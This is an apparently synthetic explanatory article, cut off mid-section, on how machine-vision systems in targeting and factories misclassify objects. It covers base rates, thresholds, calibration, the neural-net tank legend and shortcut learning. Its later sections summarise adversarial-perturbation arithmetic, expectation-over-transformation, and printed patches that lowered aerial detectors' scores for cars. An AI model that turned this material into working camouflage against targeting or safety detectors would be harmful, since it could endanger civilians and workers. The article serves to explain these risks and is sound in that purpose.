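# Misclassification and Sensor Spoofing in Military and Industrial Vision Systems

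## What do machine-vision systems decide in weapons and factories, and which errors matter?

Machine vision is the use of software to get information from images, such as what objects they contain, where those objects are and how large they are. Armed forces use it to pick out vehicles and people in footage from drones and satellites, as the US military does in Project Maven. Manufacturers use it to inspect products and guide robot arms, and some plants use cameras to stop a machine when a person comes too close. Most current systems use neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of numerical settings. Engineers adjust these settings using labelled example images until the program's outputs match the labels.

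A classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, while a detector finds objects in an image, draws a box round each and labels it. Both attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) gave a common classifier a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. It returned "castle" with a score of 0.858, followed by "palace" at 0.032 and "monastery" at 0.024. "Castle" was a decent answer, since the classifier's list had no entry for universities and so no fully correct label. Lohn then altered the image in ways that a person would hardly notice, and the same classifier returned "triceratops" with a score of 0.999. The worse answer had the higher score, which is reason enough not to read a confidence score as the chance that the label is right.

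### From the scene to the action

A vision system's label can cause harm only when a person or machine acts on it. A sensor captures the scene and sends data over a link to a model, which produces the label. The label then informs a decision, which leads to an action.

In a targeting system, a drone's camera might capture a tank under trees and send the image by radio to a ground station, where a detector draws a box with the label "tank" and a score. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) divides targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A vision model contributes mainly to finding and fixing, when staff detect a possible target, locate it and identify it. People decide whether to attack in the "target" step, which begins with validation, when staff check the candidate against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law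 of war. According to the doctrine, a platform that can both identify and attack a target may complete find and fix almost at once, with much shorter coordination and approval afterwards. People have the fewest chances to catch a wrong label when the process is shortened this way.

A factory system follows the same steps, usually with fewer people involved. A camera photographs a casting and sends the image over a cable to a computer, where a classifier returns "crack" with a score. A controller compares the score with a preset number, and an arm pushes the part into a bin. ISAGCA's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems*, a guest post on the blog of an industrial-automation security alliance, says a wrong verdict can reject a good part, make a robot drop a product, or shut a safety gate and halt the line. Those errors are visible at once, but if the system passes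 a cracked casting or misses a person, the line keeps running with no immediate sign of trouble.

### Where an error enters the chain

A model sometimes mislabels an ordinary scene even when the image is accurate. Fog, an unusual viewing angle or a type of vehicle absent from the training images can cause the error. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such differences between the training data and the data a model receives in use.

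In other cases someone alters the scene. A crew covers a vehicle, or an attacker sticks an adversarial patch on a part or a road sign. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a model mislabel or miss an object. The camera and the link work properly and deliver an accurate image of the altered scene.

An attacker can also leave the scene unchanged and use sensor spoofing, which makes a sensor or its data link report false data. In a replay attack, the attacker sends recorded normal data in place of current data. If the feed from a camera over a robot repeats yesterday's footage of an empty floor, even a perfect person detector will miss anyone who is there now.

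The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training on more images of fog may reduce errors in fog, but it will not protect against a replayed feed. A data link that verifies the source of each frame can block the replay, but it will still transmit images of an adversarial patch.

Some attacks do not fit neatly into one of these categories. Lohn changed the pixels of a stored photograph, a technique that resembles a patch. To do the same to a working system, an attacker would have to reach the image data between the lens and the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Its taxonomy uses "evasion" for changes to a deployed model's inputs, and leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. It also covers poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data before the system runs, causing the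 model to fail later.

### A correct label can still lead to a wrongful attack

An image can show that an object is a tank, but it seldom shows whether the tank is hostile, which depends on its part in the conflict. The tank may belong to an ally, or its crew may have surrendered. The Department of Defense therefore distinguishes positive identification, which is based on observed characteristics of the target, from combat identification, which characterises the target accurately enough to support a decision to engage. Validation against law and orders is a further step.

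Under NATO's joint targeting doctrine, whether something is a lawful target can depend on facts that its appearance doesn't show. Enemy combatants are almost always lawful targets, unless they are out of the fight, for example through surrender or wounds. Airports and electrical systems may serve both civilians and soldiers, so their status depends on current use, which better object labels cannot establish. When there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, the doctrine presumes that it is not.

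Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional case in which recognition software on a drone labels trucks, large boxes and, based on size and gait, four "military-aged males". An analyst infers that the boxes hold material connected with recent attacks and recommends a strike. All the labels could be accurate even if the four people were civilians clearing out a building. Airwars, which campaigns on civilian harm, wrote the story to make this point, so it illustrates how accurate labels could lead to a mistaken strike but is not evidence of how often this happens.

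Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, draw on their organisation's analysis of about 2,000 real incidents. In about half the incidents, US forces in Afghanistan had attacked civilians they mistook for the target, although the forces had assumed that civilians were harmed because they were near a valid target. Lewis and Ilachinski divide these misidentifications into misperception, where civilians appear threatening, and misassociation, where information about a real target is linked to the wrong people. For instance, a threat vehicle and a civilian vehicle may swap places under surveillance, while a detector could correctly label both "truck" throughout. These incidents were failures of a whole targeting process, not of machine vision, and they suggest a limit to what a better detector alone could prevent.

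### Counting errors, and why rare objects produce false alerts

A false positive occurs when a model reports an object that is not there, such as a tank where there is a bus. A false negative occurs when the model fails to report an object that is there, such as a tank or a person near a machine. Absurd labels need no separate category under these definitions, because a model that labeled a tank "cat" would have missed the tank, just as if it had labeled it "truck".

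Precision is the share of a model's alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of target objects that it detects. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that trigger an alert. A model can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have low precision. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass a camera, 100 of them are tanks, and the model has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It would correctly flag 90 tanks and wrongly flag 495 other vehicles, so only about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

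| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, a precision of about 15%. Yet the model classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. A model that never reported a tank would be 99% accurate. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were tanks, the same model would give 4,500 correct alerts and 250 false ones, a precision of about 95%. Precision would rise only because the base rate, the share of vehicles that are tanks, would be higher.

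Individual scores shift in the same way. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a rule for adjusting a probability that is correct at one base rate to another, provided that tanks and other vehicles each look as they did in the original data. The new odds equal the old odds times the new base-rate odds, divided by the old base-rate odds. If a model was trained on images that were half tanks, and its scores of 0.9 were right nine times in ten at that base rate, the old odds are 9 to 1. Among the 10,000 vehicles, the base-rate odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds that a vehicle with this score is a tank fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

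### When is a score high enough to act on?

Whether 15% precision is tolerable depends on what follows an alert. Let p be the probability that the object is there, C_false the cost of acting when it is not, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when it is. Count correct decisions as costless. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

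p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Elkan derived a more general form of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a money value on a life or a tank, but somebody does have to compare them. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a false positive four times as costly as a miss, which makes the threshold 0.8.

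Suppose, using invented weights, that a wrongful strike is 50 times as bad as a missed tank. The threshold for striking is then a 50/51 probability, or about 0.98, that the target is a tank. If a missed person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless machine stop, the machine should stop once the probability that someone is there exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. It can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

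The first threshold is demanding given the figures in the table. If each wrongful strike counts as 50 missed tanks, striking on every alert would be as bad as missing 495 × 50 + 10 = 24,760 tanks. Never striking would miss 100. To reach 98% precision with the same 90 correct alerts, the model could raise at most one false alert among the 9,900 other vehicles. For a strike, p also has to be the probability that the target is lawful. If a vehicle is a tank with probability 0.99, and a tank in that place is a lawful target with probability 0.9, then p is about 0.89, and even a perfect detector could not reach the threshold. The harm from an error also varies from case to case, since a strike beside a school risks more than one in open desert. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) therefore gives each case its own threshold.

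All of this assumes calibrated scores. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time, and warns that calibration often breaks when conditions differ from those of training. Calibration can also depend on object size, and a distant person appears small in an image. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) measured detectors that take their categories from text instead of a fixed list, and found that their scores were below the true rate of success by 0.38 on average for small objects and 0.21 for large ones.

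An object that a detector misses has no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so even a very low threshold cannot catch a missed person. A safety stop needs the probability that a region is empty, and *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) observes that object detectors do not supply it. Its experiments used detector scores as a stand-in. A standard correction cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for regions of one size, but for regions of other sizes the error was about as large as without the correction.

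Common practice is cruder than the formula. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) notes that evaluations of detectors often fix the threshold at 0.3 or 0.5. For calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 0.3 implies that a miss is a little over twice as bad. Tuning the threshold on familiar images is better, but the tuned threshold may not work as well on other images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a road-scene detector whose thresholds were tuned on one collection of images. When it was tested on another collection, most of its errors were misses.

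Besides acting or holding back, a system can abstain and refer the case to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises the traditional rule for forcing a verdict on every case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that referring an alert is a tenth as bad as missing a tank and that the person always decides correctly. Referral then has the lowest expected loss for any p between 0.1 and 0.998. The 585 alerts, of which 15% are correct, are therefore worth referring to a person, though they fall far short of justifying a strike.

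### Two checks are worth more than one only if they fail separately

A human reviewer or a second model also makes errors, so its value as a check depends on how often it misses the same people as the first check. The chance that both miss a person is the chance that the first misses, multiplied by the chance that the second misses given that the first has. If each misses one person in 100 and the errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If glare causes many of the first check's misses and also affects the second, so that the second misses half of the people the first misses, both miss one in 200. That is 50 times as often, even though each check still misses one in 100 when tested separately.

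Requiring a second model to agree before an alert can also reduce false alerts. If the second model in the tank example has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, 81 correct alerts and about 25 false ones remain, and precision rises from 15% to 77%. The number of missed tanks also rises, from 10 to 19, which may be acceptable before a strike. If the second model repeats every error of the first, the figures in the table do not change. For a machine stop, it is sensible to let either check stop the machine on its own, although this causes more needless stops.

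Two vision models examining the same image are unlikely to be independent checks. Alhajjar's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), written for a NATO air-power centre, explains that an input designed to confuse one model can also confuse another, a property called transferability. An attacker may therefore need no access to either model. Different types of sensor are more likely to provide an independent check. Lohn gives the example of a car whose vision system reads a stop sign as a speed limit but whose laser or radar still detects the crossing traffic, though he adds that attackers can compromise several systems or find a single point of failure. ISAGCA recommends comparing a factory camera's verdict with torque, pressure, barcode or radio-tag readings, and claims that fooling two or three sources at once is "exponentially harder". That holds only if the sources are separate. When all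 the readings cross one network, a single intruder may be able to falsify them all. The second source must also be relevant to the same question. A barcode, for example, can identify a casting but can't show whether it is cracked.

Human review can lose its independence too. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes, starts from the software's risk score and skips part of the evidence before confirming it. A reviewer who works from the same image, with the model's box and label already drawn on it, is likely to share some of the model's errors, so multiplying the two error rates would overstate the protection.

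## Why would a classifier call a tank a cat?

A classifier can call a tank a cat only if its list of labels includes both. Many general-purpose classifiers take their list from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's *browse synsets*, the official list of 1,000 labels, includes "tank, army tank, armored combat vehicle". It has no general "cat" label, but it includes tabby, tiger cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat and Egyptian cat. A model trained with these labels could label a tank "Persian cat". The labels that Lohn's classifier gave a university building, from "castle" to "triceratops", are also on the list.

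A model built for targeting would probably have a shorter list of labels, mostly vehicles. Without a cat label, it cannot make this error. It is more likely to label the tank "truck" or, if it is a detector, to draw no box at all. Those errors are harder to notice. An analyst who saw "Persian cat" over an armoured vehicle would suspect a fault at once, but might accept "truck" as plausible. The tank and the cat are only an illustration, since there is no known case of a fielded weapon confusing the two.

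### Why an unfamiliar object can get a high score

A neural network first computes a raw score for each label on its list. Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative, and a formula called softmax turns them into confidence scores between 0 and 1. It raises e, a constant of about 2.718, to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. For a model with three labels, the formula for "tank" is

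confidence(tank) = e^(tank) / (e^(tank) + e^(truck) + e^(cat)).

Suppose that a photograph of a tank produces raw scores of 4, 2 and 1.

| | Tank | Truck | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| e to that power | 54.6 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Confidence score | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Only the differences between raw scores affect the result, so raw scores of −6, −8 and −9 would give the same three confidence scores, even though all three raw scores are low. The formula also has no output for "none of these", because the confidence scores must add up to 1. Given an image of a combine harvester, the model still has to divide all its confidence among tank, truck and cat. With raw scores of 1, −3 and −4, it would classify the harvester as a tank with a confidence score of 0.98.

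The same lead in raw scores produces a lower confidence score when the list of labels is longer. If the tank photograph produced a raw score of 0 for each of 997 further labels, the confidence score for "tank" would fall from 0.84 to about 0.05. A score like the 0.999 that Lohn's classifier gave "triceratops" therefore requires a very large lead, but even such a lead is no evidence that the right label is on the list.

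In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues tested whether low confidence scores could identify unfamiliar objects. They collected 2,000 photographs of things outside the ImageNet list, such as Tyrannosaurus rex (the list includes triceratops but not T. rex). ResNet-50, a widely used network, had given each photograph a wrong label with high confidence. The researchers measured how well low confidence separated these images from familiar ones, on a scale where chance gives about 17% and a perfect result is 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and the best of the other models, which had played no part in choosing the images, scored 24.8%. Because they chose difficult images, the result does not show how often unfamiliar objects get high scores, but it does show that several models shared the weakness.

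### The tank detector that learned the weather

In the usual version of the best-known story about a tank detector, researchers working for the US Army took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half without an error. When the Pentagon tried the network on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers then noticed that they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather.

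This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story published since 1992, found no original source for any of them. The versions also conflict. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In another, the network learned to detect the angle of the shadows, because the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks in the morning and the ones without them after lunch. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the cause was a difference in brightness between two rolls of film after they were developed.

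Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the story in a 1992 article and called it a "legend". In his blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman notes that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book, also from 1992, but left out the word "legend". Neither version gives a source. Kaufman first thought the missing source was more suspicious because the event, if real, would have happened only five to ten years before the article. He withdrew that argument in 2017, after a reader pointed him to a 1964 paper on detecting tanks.

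Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall wrote that paper, which is about recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports, which prevented the researchers from publishing their results. A 1962 report on the preliminary studies describes a processing step that removes an image's absolute brightness, so a difference between sunny and cloudy days should have been of little use to the system.

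The legend most likely began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier, at which someone presented a network that detected tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that the talk concerned Kanal and Randall's work, and that people later retold his question as a finding. This is plausible, but the essay has no record that Fredkin attended their talk, and a secret project could have failed without leaving a public trace. Even so, the AI Incident Database's page for the essay links it to an incident titled "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", so anyone counting the database's entries would include a failure that probably did not occur.

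### Shortcuts with better evidence

The legend does describe a real kind of error, in which a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the object. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich reported an example from his own project, which trained a model to recognise 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day, so the patterns helped predict the class. The model performed surprisingly well, but a saliency map, an image that marks which areas most influence a model's output, showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Photographing the specimens in random order would have broken the link between bubbles and class.

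Competitors in a contest to identify fish ran into a similar problem. One of them, Gidi Shperber, described a model that solved the task almost immediately on the images supplied but failed on the organisers' separate test images. Knowing which boat a photograph came from had been enough to predict the fish.

In another often-repeated example, a network told wolves from dogs by whether the image contained snow. The researchers had trained this bad classifier on purpose, though people retell the story as an accident. They wanted to know whether people would spot the fault when shown which parts of an image had influenced the label, and almost all participants did.

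In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that the accuracy of a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% on cars from a collection called PASCAL. The drop shows that the classifier had learned something particular to ImageNet's photographs, though it does not identify what. A program could also guess better than chance which collection an image had come from. The experiment used an older type of model than today's neural networks, and accuracy did not fall close to zero for any pair of collections.

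The essay concludes that people exaggerate the problem. It argues that a modern network would be unlikely to repeat the legendary mistake, because engineers standardise the brightness of training images, randomly alter their colour and position, and usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from more than a million varied photographs. These are good reasons to doubt that a network would learn brightness alone, but they protect less well against shortcuts that survive such processing. If all the tanks in a training set stood on one sandy range and all the trucks on public roads, random changes in brightness would still leave sand under every tank. A network could then learn to recognise the sand instead, and engineers would discover the error only by testing it on tanks elsewhere.

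### Ordinary photographs that defeat a classifier

Shortcuts are one reason a model can fail under distribution shift. Hendrycks and colleagues built a test of such failures from unaltered photographs, which they called natural adversarial examples. The name refers to how they selected the photographs.

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs. Its creators chose 200 ImageNet labels that a model should not confuse, among them "tank" and "Persian cat", and downloaded photographs of these objects from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on several crops of every photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label a confidence score above 0.15. They also limited how often any one confusion could appear, and finally picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 survived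 the first filter and 80 reached the finished set.

A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled only 2.17% of the ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs with the same 200 labels, and the researchers estimated that people would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. The researchers had removed the images that this kind of network handles well, so the 2.17% understates its everyday accuracy. Results for other designs are more informative because those models weren't used to select the images. The best, a transformer (a newer type of network), reached 28.2%.

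Some of the errors were as odd as calling a tank a cat. In a series of images of a swimming alligator, the classifiers' labels changed between frames and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Other errors suggested that models had linked objects to their usual surroundings, such as shovels to snow and hummingbirds to feeders. Hendrycks and colleagues drew these explanations from looking through tens of thousands of difficult images, a method that is good for finding possible causes but gives only weak evidence of how much each one matters.

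In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested their suspicion that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused many of the errors. They replaced classifiers with detectors built on the same networks. The detectors were much more accurate, and the best reached 53.95%. This supports the idea that background matters, but it may not explain the whole gain, because detectors also learn from boxes drawn around objects, which classifiers lack.

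These scores are historical and don't limit what a 2026 model can do. By 2023 the best classifiers exceeded 95% on standard ImageNet photographs when any correct label counted. Many of their remaining errors were minor or involved fine distinctions between similar classes, but some were serious and hard to explain. Classifiers also need separate tests on infrared and aerial footage, where a tank may appear as a warm smudge or a rectangle seen from above. The errors of the road-scene detector in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* are a closer guide to field conditions. They were mostly missed objects, and a detector that missed a tank would produce no strange label for anyone to question.

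### How thousands of tiny changes add up

Lohn's "triceratops" came instead from small changes he made to the pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that needs only multiplication.

Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives the model 10,000 inputs between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose that the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To choose between "cat" and "tank", what counts is the difference between their raw scores, and each pixel has a weight in that difference. An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.05. All 10,000 changes then favour the cat. If the mean absolute weight, which ignores plus and minus signs, is 0.01, the total shift is

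10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

In the earlier example, the raw scores were 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for cat, so tank led cat by 3. After the change, cat leads tank by 2. If the tank score falls by 2.5, the cat score rises by 2.5 and the truck score stays the same, softmax gives "cat" a confidence score of 0.74, "truck" 0.16 and "tank" 0.10. A change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in a typical digital image. A change of slightly more than 0.03, or about 8 levels, would have put cat ahead of tank.

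The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If the attacker brightened or darkened each pixel by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With 10,000 weights of magnitude 0.01, the total shift would typically be about 0.05 instead of 5. A larger image also gives the attacker more small changes to add up.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Instead of fixed weights, the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker needs only a single calculation to change every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the error. Goodfellow's team tested this on a network that read handwritten digits. They changed each pixel by 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits easy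 for a person to read. The network misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those errors. On small colour photographs, a change of 0.1 made another network wrong 87.15% of the time.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, challenged Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are fooled because they are too linear. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper gives a way to calculate exactly where the bends lie along a straight line between two images. After testing several networks this way, Sotoudeh and Thakur rejected the assumption that a network is close to linear around an image. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks were much closer to linear than others, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had expected less linear models to be more resistant. The attack does work,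 and the arithmetic still shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why real networks fail.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued that mistakes on images with random noise and mistakes on deliberately altered images are two forms of the same phenomenon. The linear model shows why this could be so. Suppose "tank" leads "cat" by only 0.3, and random noise typically changes each pixel by 0.1. With the same weights as before, noise would reverse the label in about one image in 740. Even that low rate means an error lies close by, and an attacker could reach it by changing each pixel by just over 0.003, less than one brightness level.

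If Ford and colleagues are right, protecting a classifier against deliberate changes to an image should also help it handle noise and similar faults. This protection does not necessarily help with unusual scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network that had undergone adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 1.68%, slightly below the ordinary network's 2.17%.

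All of these experiments predate the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, which describe an image in text. These models aren't limited to a short list of labels, so they could answer "cat" to any image. The linear argument gives a reason to suspect that they are vulnerable too, since they also combine a very large number of pixel values. But neither that argument nor the error rates of small networks from 2014 show how often an attack on them would succeed.

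The simple calculation also leaves out most of an attacker's practical difficulties. It assumes that the attacker knows the weights and can set every pixel separately, including those that show the sky and the ground. It also ignores limits on pixel values, such as the fact that a white pixel cannot become brighter. A tank's crew can alter only what the camera sees, for instance with paint, nets or printed patterns, and the disguise has to keep fooling the classifier as the distance, light and viewing angle change.

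## Can a real vehicle be disguised from a detector outdoors?

Researchers have lowered detectors' confidence that a car was present by putting printed patterns on real cars outdoors. The effect was weaker and less predictable than in edited images, and the largest reductions came from a trial in which the attacker knew everything about the detector. The outdoor trials described below used ordinary cars, so they are indirect evidence about tanks.

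### Why a pattern that works in a file can fail on an object

In the earlier linear example, the tiny changes added up because each one matched the sign of its pixel's weight. When the pattern is on a vehicle, a small movement can shift it one pixel to the left in the image, so each change is multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight instead. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, most of the effects cancel out. Turning the vehicle reduces the pattern's effect even more, because it distorts the pattern and hides part of it from the camera.

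A decal loses detail when a camera sees it from a distance. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) gives figures for a decal 2 metres wide, seen from almost directly above, when each image pixel covers 5.6 cm. The decal is then only about 36 pixels across, so if its design has 256 coloured dots along each side, about seven dots in each direction blend into one pixel. The colours also change, because shade darkens them, glare washes them out and no printer can reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Movement during the exposure blurs the remaining detail.

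By 2017, several researchers had found that altered images often stopped fooling a model after small changes in viewing angle or distance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues titled their paper that year *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*.

### One pattern for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that the reassurance was premature. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a single surface pattern that works on average over many simulated views. It chooses the altered surface x′ that maximises

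E_t[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ × E_t[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original surface, and t is a randomly chosen view, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. P(target | t(x′)) is the classifier's confidence in the attacker's chosen label in that view, and E_t is the average over all views. The second part penalizes visible change, where d measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

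Using the logarithm favours patterns that work in every view over patterns that work very well in only some. Suppose one pattern gives the chosen label scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 in three views, while another gives 0.6 in all three. The first has the higher average score (0.66 against 0.6), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−0.51 against −1.54), so the method selects the second.

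Athalye and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained on ImageNet, with full access to its internal settings. In simulation, they recoloured each of 10 digital objects in 20 ways, each meant to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4% of views. They then 3D-printed two objects in colour and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier gave a turtle the chosen label, "rifle", in 82% of its photographs, another wrong label in 16% and the correct label in 2%. For a baseball with the chosen label "espresso", the corresponding figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. The classifier labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time.

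The turtle showed that changing the viewpoint is not enough to protect a classifier. It is weaker evidence about vehicles, because the attackers had complete knowledge of the classifier and the object was small enough to print. Athalye and colleagues also found that a pattern generally has to change the surface more to work over a wider range of views. A pattern meant to disguise a tank from every side and at every range would therefore tend to be conspicuous.

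### Hiding a vehicle is different from giving it a false label

The turtle's makers wanted one particular wrong label. Most research on vehicles has the easier aim of lowering the detector's score below the threshold, so that no box appears. Someone looking at the footage might still notice a brightly patterned car, but they may never see it if software selects which images to show them.

The best-known story about giving a tank a false label comes from Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist who managed a programme on deceiving AI at DARPA, the US defence research agency. She described a vision system that mistook a tank covered with small pictures of cows for a herd. No published paper seems to give the detector, the distance or the number of images, so the account does not show how reliably the trick worked.

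Siegelmann's tank also fools the model in a different way from the turtle. The pattern on the turtle did not look like a rifle to a person. A model that reports cows on the tank has correctly recognised pictures of cows but mistaken them for real animals, as it might with a photograph on a billboard. This disguise requires no knowledge of the model's settings, but a person would see at once that something was wrong.

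### Patches on cars seen from above

Den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, studied patches meant to hide large military assets from a detector that uses aerial images. They pasted the patches into images rather than printing them. Even then, the patches became less effective as the viewing distance increased.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, went further and printed their patches. They filmed three cars, in a side street from a building at a height of 40 metres and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Some patches lay on a car's roof, and others were strips on the ground around it. The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used model that the team had trained further on overhead images of cars. They designed the patches with complete knowledge of this detector.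 The videos contain 5,783 frames with patches and 1,568 without. At 25 frames a second, the patched footage lasts less than four minutes, so it contains far fewer than 5,783 independent views.

The team measured the objectness score, which is the detector's score for whether a box contains any object. The table shows the average score with the patch divided by the average score without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the score fell by three quarters.

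| Scene and car | Patch on roof | Strips around car |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, grey | 0.251 to 0.343 | 0.429 |
| Side street, white | 0.197 to 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Car park, grey | 0.509 | not tested |
| Car park, white | 0.746 | not tested |
| Car park, blue | 0.208 | not tested |

The ranges cover sun, shade and movement. The same white car kept about a quarter of its score in the side street and three quarters in the car park, so a crew could not have known in advance how well the patch would work. A lower score doesn't always hide a car. In one example, strips on the ground cut a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288, which would have hidden it from a system with a threshold of 0.5 but not from one with a threshold of 0.25.

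The outdoor trial compared patched cars with bare ones, so the effect of the pattern is hard to separate from the effect of covering part of the roof. Du and colleagues' digital tests suggest that covering matters. When they pasted random patterns onto car roofs in images, scores fell by an average of 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. In the real car park, scores for two of the three patched cars fell by 49% and 25%, no more than the average for random patterns in edited images of the same place. The real reductions of 66% to 80% in the side street are harder to explain by covering alone.

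Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital experiment in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, again attacking YOLOv3 with full knowledge of the model. In edited images of the side street, strips around a car cut the objectness score by 85.51% on average, and a roof patch cut it by 72.59%. They also report outdoor ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof patch, but these should not count as a second trial because the table cites Du and colleagues, and every ratio and both video frame totals match the 2021 data.

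Their digital results strengthen the doubt about random patterns. Average precision, which combines missed cars and false detections into one figure, was 56% for bare cars. A random patch on the roof reduced it to 20%, and an optimised one to 6%. Most of the drop therefore came from adding a patch at all, rather than from optimising its pattern.

The strips worked better than the roof patch in edited images but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground depend on exact placement. This is plausible, but Du and colleagues' trial has only two outdoor results for the strips, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

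Both teams also designed patches with simulated rain, snow and fog, expecting this to make them more robust. Both found that these patches lowered the objectness score less than patches designed without simulated weather, even in simulated bad weather. In Woo and Lee's results, however, they lowered average precision slightly more.

### A faint pattern in the video feed

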